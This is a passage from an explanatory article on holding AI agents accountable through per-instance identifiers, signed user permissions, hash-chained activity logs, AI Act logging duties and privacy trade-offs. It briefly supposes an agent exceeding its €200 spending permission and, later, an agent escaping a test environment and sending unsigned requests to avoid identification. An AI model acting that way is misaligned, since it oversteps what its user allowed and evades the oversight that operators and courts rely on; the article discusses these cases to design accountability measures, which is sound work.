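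A valid signature ties a request to OpenAI, but not to the person who gave the instruction. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of a system its own identifier, linked to details such as its developer, operator and any past incidents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) adds a signed permission from the user.

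For example, a permission might let an agent spend up to €200 on train tickets before Friday. If the agent orders a €900 ticket, the seller can refuse. If the seller accepts, the permission shows that the agent exceeded its instructions, which would help a court decide who should pay. Google announced a payment protocol with similar signed permissions in September 2025. Identifiers that work for every kind of agent are still mostly proposals.

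### Activity logs

An investigator who has identified an agent still needs to learn why it acted. A good activity log records the instruction, the model version, each tool the agent used and what the tool returned. The operator can make later tampering detectable by including in each entry a hash of the previous one. Changing entry 500 would then change every later hash, and the operator could not hide the change if it had already given the latest hash to an outsider.

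This doesn't stop an operator from never recording an action. Signed requests can help reveal such omissions because the recipient has records too. If a hospital's server holds 1,000 signed requests from an agent and the operator's log lists only 990 of them, the operator must account for the missing ten.

Many business products already keep such logs. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to generate logs automatically, and their users must generally keep those logs for at least six months. The Digital Omnibus delayed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest. Even then, an agent that shops or writes software will often fall outside the high-risk categories.

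Identifiers and signatures are least effective for the agents that most worry regulators. An agent that escapes from a test environment can send unsigned requests, and so can a criminal running an open-weight model at home. Websites can't reliably tell software from people, so to reject all unsigned traffic from software, they would probably have to demand identification from human visitors too.

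### The cost to privacy

If every agent had one permanent number, a pharmacy and a dating site could compare their records and learn that the same person's agent had visited both. The operator could instead give the agent a different number for each site and keep the table that links the numbers, releasing an entry only under a court order. This is similar to how number plates work. However, the table would attract hackers and governments that want to watch their critics.

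A zero-knowledge proof could show that some registered person is responsible for an agent without revealing who. But then nobody could trace the agent to that person after it did harm, unless the design let an authority reveal who it was.

Logs are more intrusive than identifiers because they can contain everything a user asked for. An operator can limit the intrusion by encrypting the logs, deleting them after a fixed period and giving investigators only the entries about a particular incident.

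When an agent reads public web pages, a signature that identifies the company behind it seems enough, since a site can complain to that company or block that company. Linking an agent to a named person is easier to justify when the agent does something that already requires people to identify themselves, such as moving money between bank accounts.
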